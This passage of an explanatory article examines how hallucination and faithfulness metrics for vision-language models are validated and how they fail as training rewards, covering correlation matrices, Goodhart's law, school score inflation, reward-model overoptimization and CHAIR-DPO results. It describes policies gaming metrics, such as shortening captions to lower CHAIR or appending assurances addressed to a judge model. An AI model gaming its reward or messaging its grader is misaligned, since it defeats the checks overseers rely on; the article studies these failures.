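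This result is weaker than it looks, because every judge-scored benchmark in the test measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, is scored without a judge. The attempt to separate the effects of judge scoring and measuring refusal therefore depends heavily on that benchmark. It ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, which may be a method effect. But choosing the safer of two options is also a different task from refusing a harmful request, and a model could choose correctly every time and still comply with harmful requests.

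The team also rescored four benchmarks with a different judge, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. So the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular judge, but this check can't separate judging from refusal either.

The study's comparison of bias benchmarks is more convincing because it is closer to a full matrix. Several of these benchmarks score race and gender bias separately. If the scores measured what they are labeled as measuring, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than the gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark agreed more, and the average correlations differed by 0.72.

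None of the 56 benchmarks is labeled as a test of faithfulness. The nearest is TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of factuality that the study groups under knowledge. The study also includes two summarization benchmarks, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, but scores them with ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with a reference. Hallucination benchmarks with the same judge probably agree partly because of the judge, given the known biases of judge models, but this is therefore an inference. Testing it would require several hallucination benchmarks and benchmarks for another construct, each scored with and without a judge.

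In the meantime, a developer can use the study's relabelling test on a single benchmark. The test takes the benchmark's average correlation with tests of another concept and subtracts its average correlation with tests of its own concept, ignoring whether each correlation is positive or negative. A positive result suggests that the label is wrong. For accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95 percent interval of 0.07 to 0.23. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Anyone with a new hallucination benchmark could run the same test against reasoning and also check whether the benchmark's scores correlate with answer length.

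### When general ability raises every score

More capable models tend to do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate highly even if they measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that, excluding summarization, benchmarks for different capabilities correlated as strongly on average as benchmarks for the same capability. The team acknowledges that it didn't correct for general ability.

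A partial correlation removes the part of an agreement that a third variable can account for:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) ÷ √((1 − r₁g²) × (1 − r₂g²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with general ability. If two hallucination scores correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with general ability, the partial correlation is 0.11 ÷ 0.51, or 0.22, so controlling for general ability removes most of the apparent agreement.

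But more than 0.22 may reflect faithfulness, because if capable models really are more faithful, the subtraction removes some of the construct along with the contamination. Campbell and Fiske faced the same difficulty with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variance. That factor might have come from experience in industrial workshops, which the test was meant to capture, or from skill at multiple-choice questions. They thought it could not be interpreted without adding methods and traits that differed more.

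Latent-factor models try to separate these influences by treating each observed score as a mixture of unobserved variables. In the basic form,

x = Lf + e

x is a list of one model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L is a table of weights (called loadings) that says how much each ability affects each benchmark, and e is error. Two hallucination benchmarks have convergent validity if both have substantial loadings on the same factor. They have discriminant validity if a coverage benchmark has a much smaller loading on it.

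Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when a single factor explains much of the variance in language models' benchmark scores, it is often a stand-in for model size. In one earlier study he reviews, a single factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in the results of 591 models. Factor models designed for people don't account for size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size affects abilities, and abilities plus error determine scores. On a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, this model removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws.

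Kearns tested his model on reasoning and other general tasks, so the question remains open for faithfulness. His model also requires each evaluated model's size, which developers of closed models often keep secret. And the models on a leaderboard aren't a random sample. Companies may release only those that did well in internal tests, which can distort the correlations that a factor model has to explain.

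A factor model can also include a factor for each method, such as one for the judge and one for the object list. The worked example has too few scores for this. Its four scores give six correlations, but a model with two construct factors and two method factors has ten unknowns: eight loadings, the correlation between the constructs and the correlation between the methods. Three constructs and three methods would give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns. But Marsh and colleagues warn that such models often fail to reach a solution or produce impossible ones, such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to fit them. They therefore return to comparing correlations directly.

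Latent variables can also help at the level of single questions. In the simplest version of item response theory, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* fits this formula to pairs of benchmarks, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities predict held-out answers better, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

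Prediction scores run from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Allowing for separate abilities raised the score by an average of 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. The average gain was 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks. It was 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so this test gives little reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities. Faithfulness and coverage would be a natural pair to test next.

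### When faithfulness is not one thing

Two good metrics should agree only weakly if they measure different kinds of error. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* tests detectors that use the geometry of a model's internal states, using artificial data in which correctness, confidence, relevance, coherence and completeness are varied separately. Different detectors picked up different types of hallucination, and many were also sensitive to a change of subject, such as from mathematics to history. Comparing the detectors on ordinary data might have shown only that they disagreed.

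One response is to split faithfulness into errors about objects, attributes and relations, and give each its own place in the matrix. Another is to treat the total as a composite. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* mentions the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate with one another. A hallucination score could likewise add up errors with separate causes. Low correlations among its parts would then not count against the score, but someone would have to validate each part and justify the weights. Two composites with different weights could also rank models differently without either being wrong.

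### When there is no trusted standard

The matrix doesn't require a perfect measure for comparison, but it can't detect a fault that all the methods share. If every judge in a study accepts true statements that the source doesn't support, the judges' scores will agree but reflect factuality rather than faithfulness.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that before building a benchmark, researchers start with a theory of which tasks make up a capability and how it relates to other capabilities. They then design and validate a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores, and check whether the correlations match the theory's predictions. For reasoning, for example, an established theory of human abilities predicts a positive relation with working memory, and Freiesleben also expects no relation with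 emotional intelligence.

There is no comparable theory of faithfulness, but some predictions are possible. Models that invent fewer objects should also tend to get fewer colours wrong, since avoiding either error requires attention to the image. Knowing more about the world should improve factuality, but it should help much less when a model has to summarize a passage that puts the source of the Nile in the wrong country. It may even hurt, because a well-informed model might correct the mistake. A faithfulness score that rises with world knowledge on such passages is probably measuring factuality.

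Freiesleben prefers this approach to Borsboom's causal account partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. That objection is weaker here, because editing a caption tests the score without assuming anything about the model that wrote it. Editing captions can also reveal a fault that all the judges share, which correlations among them would miss.

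When predictions and data conflict, either the theory or the benchmark may be wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first, because machine learning is only beginning to develop good validation methods. He also points out that changing the theory changes the meaning of the construct.

In the worked example, the correlations between faithfulness and coverage are −0.65 and 0.60. No single theory of how the two are related fits both results, so at least one method needs to be fixed. The correlation of 0.45 between the two faithfulness scores is more ambiguous, because the judge may be grading style or catching errors of colour and position that can't be detected from the object list. Researchers should write down which result they expect before they calculate anything, because a positive or a negative correlation between faithfulness and coverage would be easy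 to explain afterwards.

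## Why a score that ranks models well can fail as a reward

Using a score as a reward produces a new model, which the tests described so far could not have included, and pushes it towards whatever the score favours. Something similar happened when officials began to reward and punish schools for pupils' test results, and researchers have measured how this affected the scores.

### Score inflation in schools

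Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, stated the general problem in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) treats score inflation in schools, where test scores rise by more than pupils' mastery of the subject, as an instance of this law.

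Measuring it takes an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) used a test that a large, high-poverty American school district had dropped. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986, and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics results as grade equivalents. A typical American pupil scores 3.7 in the spring of third grade, and 0.1 is about one month of schooling.

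| Test | Year | Median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, official | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, official | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, official | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, audit | 1990 | 3.8 |

The official results dipped when the test changed and then recovered fully, but the audit showed no such recovery. About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, and their median mathematics score was at the 67th national percentile on Test B but only the 51st on Test C, a difference of seven months of schooling.

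To check whether the pupils had not tried because the test had no consequences, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with new questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. This form had no consequences either, yet the scores came within one month and two percentile points of the official results. A third group took a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, such as open-ended ones. After adjusting for difficulty with results from two other districts, the researchers found that these pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on Test B.

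Running CHAIR on new photographs is the captioning equivalent of giving a parallel form of a test, with new questions in the same format. A model trained to score well on CHAIR could therefore do well on the new photographs without improving on a different measure of faithfulness.

The results for reading were weaker. The median pupil had the same grade equivalent on both tests and was only four percentile points lower on Test C. The comparison over time also needs some care, because the 1986 scores on Test C came from years when it was the official test and may have been inflated themselves. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the study did not identify the district or the tests. The complaint is fair because nobody else can re-examine the results, although the district took part only on condition of confidentiality.

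*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas's state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Because scores rose on both tests, checking only the direction of change would have missed most of the problem.

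### Why the correlation stops holding

Koretz and Béguin explain inflation by dividing a test into performance elements, the separate skills and habits that affect either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. An element's test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes:

test weight = ∂score ÷ ∂element

Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion. For someone who uses CHAIRi to draw conclusions about faithfulness, the weights might look like this:

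| Element | Test weight | Inference weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not inventing listed objects | High | High |
| Getting colours and relations right | Zero | High |
| Choosing nouns that are not on the list | High | Zero |

When little depends on a test, leaving skills out of it does limited harm. Pupils who are good at the tested topics tend to be good at the others, so a sample of topics can stand for the whole subject. Once the stakes rise, teachers work on the tested elements, and performance on these can change while performance on everything else does not. A high correlation between test scores and mastery of the subject, measured before the stakes rose, is then no longer evidence that a higher score reflects improvement in the whole subject.

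Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways of preparing pupils that have this effect. In reallocation, teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones. Pupils do improve at the tested topics, but it is a mistake to treat their total score as a measure of the whole subject. Similarly, a captioning model might get better at the 80 listed objects and no better at colours. In coaching, pupils learn incidental details of the test. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam told them that questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers, so they could use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A model that writes "a fountain" where it used to write "an umbrella" has learned a similar trick, and its CHAIR score is misleading even as a measure of how many objects it invents.

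In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz pointed out that even a test with entirely appropriate content produces inflated scores if schools neglect other important material. Scores inflate only if the test is somewhat predictable, because teachers have to know something about it in advance. By that standard, a faithfulness metric is more vulnerable to inflation than a school exam, because the word list or judge prompt usually stays the same throughout training and the policy receives a score for every answer.

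### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Machine-learning researchers usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

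**Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests 40 checkpoints on 500 photographs and keeps the best. That checkpoint is probably better than average, but it probably also benefited from the choice of photographs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where real quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

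expected real lead = observed lead × variance of real quality ÷ total variance

If real differences make up 80 percent of the variance in scores, a checkpoint that scores 5 points above average should be about 4 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to correct for, because we can use Bayes's theorem to discount the winning score.

**Extremal.** Optimization can push a model into a range where the relation between score and construct no longer holds. Among ordinary captions, those with fewer invented objects from the list may well have fewer errors of every kind. But training could produce captions with no listed words, which get a perfect CHAIRi score. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Ordinary captions don't show where the relation stops holding, so the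 failure is hard to anticipate from them.

A score that ranks models well can fail as a reward if it depends on a feature that correlates with faithfulness but doesn't cause it. For example, accurate citations and faithfulness may go together because both result from close use of the source document. If a judge gives higher scores to answers with citations and a developer uses those scores as a reward, the model may add citations without using the document any more closely. Its answers then have more citations but the same number of unsupported claims.

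In the adversarial case, someone with other goals responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A policy might, without any intention to deceive, end its answers with a sentence assuring the judge that it has verified every claim. In one version that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, an incentive leads the agent to change something that affects the metric but had always been constant. If no answer in the validation data contained a message to the judge, the validation study could not have revealed that such messages raise the score.

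### An illustration with brevity

A small invented model shows how far ranking and training can come apart. Let f be a model's faithfulness and b the brevity of its answers, both measured from the level of the model we are about to train. The metric rewards both:

score = f + b

Suppose f and b are independent across existing models, and faithfulness accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the score. The correlation between score and faithfulness is then √0.8, or about 0.89, which would look excellent in a validation study. If f and b are also normally distributed, the formula for regressional error implies that about 80 percent of a high-scoring model's lead over the average reflects faithfulness.

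Now suppose we train a model on this score, and that training maximises

f + b − f²/2 − b²/8

The two subtracted terms represent either the difficulty of learning a change or a penalty on moving the model away from its starting point. For the same distance, the brevity term is a quarter the size of the faithfulness term. At the optimum both derivatives are zero, so 1 − f = 0 and 1 − b/4 = 0, which gives f = 1 and b = 4. The score rises by 5, and 4 of those points, or 80 percent, come from brevity.

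The correlation of 0.89 depends on how existing models differ. The changes that training makes depend on the metric's weights and on which properties are easy to change, and comparing existing models doesn't measure how easy they are to change. A higher correlation therefore gives limited protection. If we halve the weight on brevity, so that the score is f + b/2, the correlation rises to 0.97, but training then gives f = 1 and b = 2, and brevity still accounts for half the gain in the score.

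Faithfulness improved in this example, so a developer might not mind the inflation. But very short answers leave things out. Suppose an answer's overall value is f − b²/16, and we multiply both penalty terms by a number k to make the penalty stronger or weaker.

| k | Faithfulness gain | Brevity gain | Score gain | Change in overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
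| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, but the overall value rises and then falls. Faithfulness accounts for 20 percent of the score gain in every row. In this model, a stronger penalty limits how far training goes but does not change the share of the gain that comes from real improvement rather than the shortcut.

### The measured curves

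Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. They studied reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because new human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

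They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a KL of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

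best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × ln d)

Here a and c are constants fitted to the data separately for each method; a describes the early gain, and c describes how quickly it wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/c − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000.

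Larger proxies had a smaller c, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. More training data for the proxy also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Gold scores for the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same distance, although this comparison covers only two sizes.

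Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal error. If independent noise of the kind in their formula were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly, and would not peak. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough. That judgement applies to the GPT-3 models of 2022 and is no reassurance about current models.

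The distance d is useful for tracking a single training run but poor for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same gain. Some changes to a policy increase d without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. A KL limit that was safe in one project may therefore be too loose in another.

The gold standard in these experiments was a model, so the experiments don't capture any gap between the labels and what people want. The proxies were models trained to predict the gold score, which makes the results more relevant to judge models than to CHAIR. CHAIR relies on a fixed word list, which doesn't improve with more parameters or more comparisons, so its errors may not follow the same curve.

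*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended the work to DPO and related methods in 2024. These methods don't train a separate reward model, so the researchers replaced the gold score with the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training changed how the win rate related to distance, but it did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A developer who finds that a faithfulness reward favours short answers should therefore not assume that a length correction will solve the problem.

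Theoretical work suggests that the shape of the error distribution matters as much as the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, optimizing the measure does little harm. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without assuming that the error is independent of the goal, which suits faithfulness metrics because their errors often depend on what the text contains.

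Most faithfulness scores have a maximum, so they cannot produce the unlimited errors of a power law. However, very different texts can tie for the best possible score. Once most of a model's captions have a CHAIRi of 0, training on the metric does not favor a detailed caption over "A natural scene".

### When an imperfect reward still helps

Training on an imperfect score can still improve a model. The gold score in the 2022 experiments rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have had a better model than at the start. Koretz and Béguin accept that an accountability system can have a strongly positive net effect despite its distortions. Texas may be an example. Its fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils nationwide. Klein and colleagues found much larger gains on the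 state test, so the improvement on that test was probably part inflation and part real. The testing programme's contribution to the real part is less clear, since full statewide testing only began in 1994.

Whether a faithfulness reward helps depends first on how hard real improvement is compared with taking shortcuts. If we swap the two difficulty values in the brevity model, training gives f = 4 and b = 1, and 80 percent of the gain comes from faithfulness. A developer can make shortcuts less rewarding, for instance by adding a coverage score so that dropping true objects loses points.

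Some ways of inflating a score harm the reader more than others. If a policy inflates its score by repeating a true statement, the reader loses some time, but the answer is no less faithful. If it replaces specific claims with vague ones, the reader loses information.

A strong KL penalty can help by keeping the policy close to the kind of text on which people validated the metric, but the experimental support for this is modest. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty worked much like early stopping, and at a given distance it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a developer still has to find out where to stop, which requires a held-out measure because the target metric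 keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

The penalty also discourages some shortcuts much more than others. If a fraction p of the starting model's answers have some property, a policy that writes only such answers, and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, has a KL divergence of −ln p from the starting model. When one answer in ten is short and vague, writing only short, vague answers gives a divergence of 2.3. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that increases the total reward if it raises the average score by more than 0.23. For a trick that appears in one answer in a million, the divergence is 13.8, so the average score would have to rise by more than 1.38, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A KL penalty therefore discourages unusual behaviour more than it discourages the model's existing habits, which usually include vagueness and brevity.

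Developers can look for such habits before training. They can have the starting model write 64 answers to each input, keep the one with the highest target score, and ask people to compare the selected answers with randomly chosen ones. This selection has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 from the starting model. If the selected answers are mostly shorter or vaguer and not more faithful, reinforcement learning on the same score will probably favour the same changes. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related in similar ways under this kind of selection and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher gold score. The test can miss tricks that the starting model almost never produces, because 64 samples are unlikely to include one.

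## What happens when models are trained against object lists

Object lists are easy to turn into a training signal because a program can score thousands of answers without a human reader or a judge model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, a method that chooses training pairs for DPO using CHAIRi, the share of a caption's object mentions that are false.

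### How CHAIR-DPO works

The team started from LLaVA-Instruct-665k, a public collection of images with conversations about them, and trained two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B. The pipeline has five steps:

1. The model writes two answers to a question about an image, and the program ignores the answer that came with the data.
2. An object detector lists what is in the image, using only the 80 MSCOCO classes.
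3. The program finds object words in each answer with CHAIR's own synonym list, and counts as false any object that the detector did not report.
4. The answer with the lower CHAIRi becomes the preferred one. If the two scores are equal, the program discards the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs, and the team keeps the checkpoint with the lowest CHAIRi on 500 held-out samples.

CHAIRi is therefore used to select both the training pairs and the checkpoint. Discarding ties removed nearly 90 percent of the data, leaving 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B. The team found that discarding them mostly improved the hallucination scores. But two answers with no false objects always tie, so none of the remaining pairs teach the model to prefer the fuller of two accurate answers.

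The comparison also favours short answers, even though CHAIRi is a rate and seems not to depend on length. Suppose one answer names four objects and the other eight, and each mention has an independent 10 percent chance of being false. Both answers have an expected CHAIRi of 10 percent. But the short one has a 66 percent chance of containing no errors, compared with 43 percent for the long one, and it has the lower CHAIRi in about 57 percent of the pairs that don't tie. The advantage is larger if models make more mistakes towards the end of a long answer.

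The detector also distorts the training signal. Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR's record of true objects from two sources because either one alone missed too much, but CHAIR-DPO relies only on the detector. If the detector overlooks a small cup, an answer that correctly mentions the cup can be ranked below one that doesn't, so the model may learn to mention only objects the detector finds easily.

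### What the training changed

The team tried three values of β, the weight that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. Object HalBench is another caption test on MSCOCO photographs.

| Score | Before | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, captions with a false object (CHAIRs) | 50.6 | 20.8 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
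| MSCOCO, false mentions (CHAIRi) | 13.9 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Object HalBench, captions with a false object | 47.4 | 20.1 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| AMBER, captions with a false object (Hal) | 35.0 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| AMBER, false mentions (CHAIRi) | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.7 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 46.6 |

These are large improvements, but a rough estimate suggests that training removed more true objects from the captions than false ones. In a set of photographs with 100 annotated objects, the model before training would mention 51.7 of them and, at a CHAIRi of 7.6 percent, about 4.3 objects that aren't there. At β = 0.2, it would mention 46.6 real objects and about 1.4 false ones. The 5.1-point drop in coverage therefore means 5.1 fewer true objects, compared with about 2.8 fewer false ones. This estimate assumes that captions name each object once and that averages over captions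 behave like pooled counts.

By the same arithmetic, the model appears to lose more true objects for each false one removed as β is loosened. Training at β = 0.5 removes 2.3 false objects and loses 3.0 true ones. Loosening β from 0.5 to 0.2 removes only another 0.5 false objects and loses 2.1 more true ones. A developer who looked only at CHAIRi would choose the loosest setting.

LLaVA-MORE-8B had a better tradeoff on AMBER. At β = 0.2, its CHAIRi fell from 8.1 to 2.6 percent and its coverage from 53.2 to 49.7 percent, or roughly one true object lost for each false one removed. But it also lost general ability. Its accuracy fell from 39.4 to 36.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, from 76.3 to 74.2 percent on science questions, and from 61.8 to 59.0 percent on questions about diagrams. Its perception score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 1,531.5 to 1,412.6.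 The model did slightly better on questions about video, and LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on MME and MMMU, so the training doesn't always cause these losses. Compagnoni and colleagues call the losses "more than acceptable" given the drop in hallucination, which is fair for a captioning tool but not for an assistant whose users ask about diagrams.

### Three benchmarks that all count objects

All three hallucination benchmarks in the table use CHAIR-type scores, so they may agree with the training signal only because they are versions of it.

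The model seems to invent fewer objects of the kinds that people put on lists. Its gains carried over to AMBER, which has its own photographs, annotators and object list. That shouldn't have happened if the model had learned only the detector's blind spots or the gaps in the synonym list. Object HalBench also doesn't depend on CHAIR's string matching, because it uses GPT-3.5 to pick out the objects in a caption.

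The gains varied by benchmark. At β = 0.2, the share of captions with a false object fell by 82 percent on Object HalBench and 72 percent on MSCOCO, but by 58 percent on AMBER, the benchmark least similar to the training signal. School scores showed the same pattern when researchers gave pupils an audit test, and it may indicate some score inflation here too. AMBER's different photographs and lower starting rate could also explain the smaller drop.

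The reply also doesn't address the larger problem, which is that none of these scores changes when a description gives an object the wrong colour or invents something that no list contains. In their sample captions, Compagnoni and colleagues highlight new details from the trained models as improvements, including a spreadsheet on a laptop screen and contrails above a beach. Both may well be in the pictures, but neither is an MSCOCO class, so the training signal would have been the same if the model had made them up.

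In another sample, the original model described a woman painting a wall, then added two people and a chair that weren't there. The trained model left these out, but it also left out a couch, which the team had not marked as an error. The caption shrank from 86 words to 52. The team doesn't report average caption lengths, so it is hard to know how typical this is.

### Shorter captions and lower scores

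REVERSE, a rival method in the same comparison that trains a model to check its own text and rewrite doubtful parts, lost far more coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues report that it reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER captions with a false object to 10.2 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for CHAIR-DPO at its loosest setting, but coverage fell from 51.7 to 26.9 percent. Individual mentions were still more likely to be false than with CHAIR-DPO (4.0 against 3.0 percent), so REVERSE's better caption-level score apparently came from mentioning about half as much. By the rough count above, it lost about eight true objects for each false one it removed.

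More recent work measures length directly. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that control which parts of the input the model draws on) whose attention to the image drops when LLaVA-1.5-7B mentions an object that isn't there. They then trained only 32 of the model's 1,024 heads, with human MSCOCO captions as the preferred answers and the model's own hallucinated captions as the rejected ones. A second part of their method makes object words less likely whenever those heads pay little attention to the image.

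On 400 photographs, CHAIRs fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent and CHAIRi from 15.6 to 9.6 percent. The average caption also shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Sandhu and colleagues attribute much of the shortening to their training pairs, in which the human captions are shorter than the model's. A developer can make the same mistake with any metric by pairing short accurate texts with long inaccurate ones.

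To find out whether length explained the result, they gave both models the same limit on the number of tokens.

| Token limit | Original: CHAIRs | Original: words | Adapted: CHAIRs | Adapted: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 43.7 |

The adapted model did better at every token limit, by 23 percent at 64 tokens and 58 percent at 128. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that the gain isn't just an effect of the cut-off, but say a properly length-matched comparison is still missing. A limit shortens only the longest captions, and the adapted model still wrote about half as much.

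Two cells of the table allow a fairer comparison because their captions are closer in length. The original model wrote 49.5 words at the 64-token limit, and the adapted model wrote 43.7 at the 128-token limit. Between these two, the difference in CHAIRs is 6.5 points, compared with 14 in the main result, and the difference in CHAIRi is 1.5 points, compared with 6.0. Some improvement therefore remains, but more than half of the gain in the main result seems to come from writing shorter captions. This comparison is still imperfect because the 64-token limit cuts off the original model's captions partway through.

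The adapted model's CHAIRs fell from 23.0 to 21.5 percent when the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens. This shouldn't happen if the model always picks the most probable next word, as the original model did, because a higher limit can then only add words to the end of a caption, and any errors already in it remain. The drop suggests that some other setting changed between the runs.

Comparing the two CHAIR scores can also show when a model is simply describing less. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of adjusting LLaVA-1.5-7B while it writes. One, VTI, lowered CHAIRs from 53.0 to 36.0 percent while captions shrank from 96.1 to 78.3 words. CHAIRi rose slightly, from 15.3 to 15.6 percent, so the objects the model did mention were no more likely to be real.

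The team's own method, EGDR, did better, with a CHAIRs of 29.0 percent, a CHAIRi of 13.6 percent and captions of 87.6 words. But here too CHAIRs fell by nearly half and CHAIRi by only a ninth. That could happen if the captions used almost as many words to name fewer listed objects, or if the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer captions. Alvi and colleagues don't report coverage, which would distinguish these explanations, though they suggest adding it. Word count can't replace coverage, because a model can fill a caption with remarks about the atmosphere.

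Some methods shorten text by design. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate how much the image influences each new word and stop the caption early if the image's share of the influence falls below a threshold (7 percent for LLaVA-1.5). This is a sensible way to avoid unsupported text, and the team reports recall and length alongside CHAIR, so readers can see what the captions lose.

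Models can also lose coverage when the training target isn't CHAIR. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on RLHF-V, a data set of human corrections to models' answers. The model's score on a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge can see the image rose from 2.75 to 3.26, but its recall fell from 68.1 to 64.3 percent and its score on a helpfulness test fell from 80.9 to 70.6. The team considered reporting CHAIR too, but decided against it because the scores didn't always match the models' quality.

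### Fewer false objects without lost coverage

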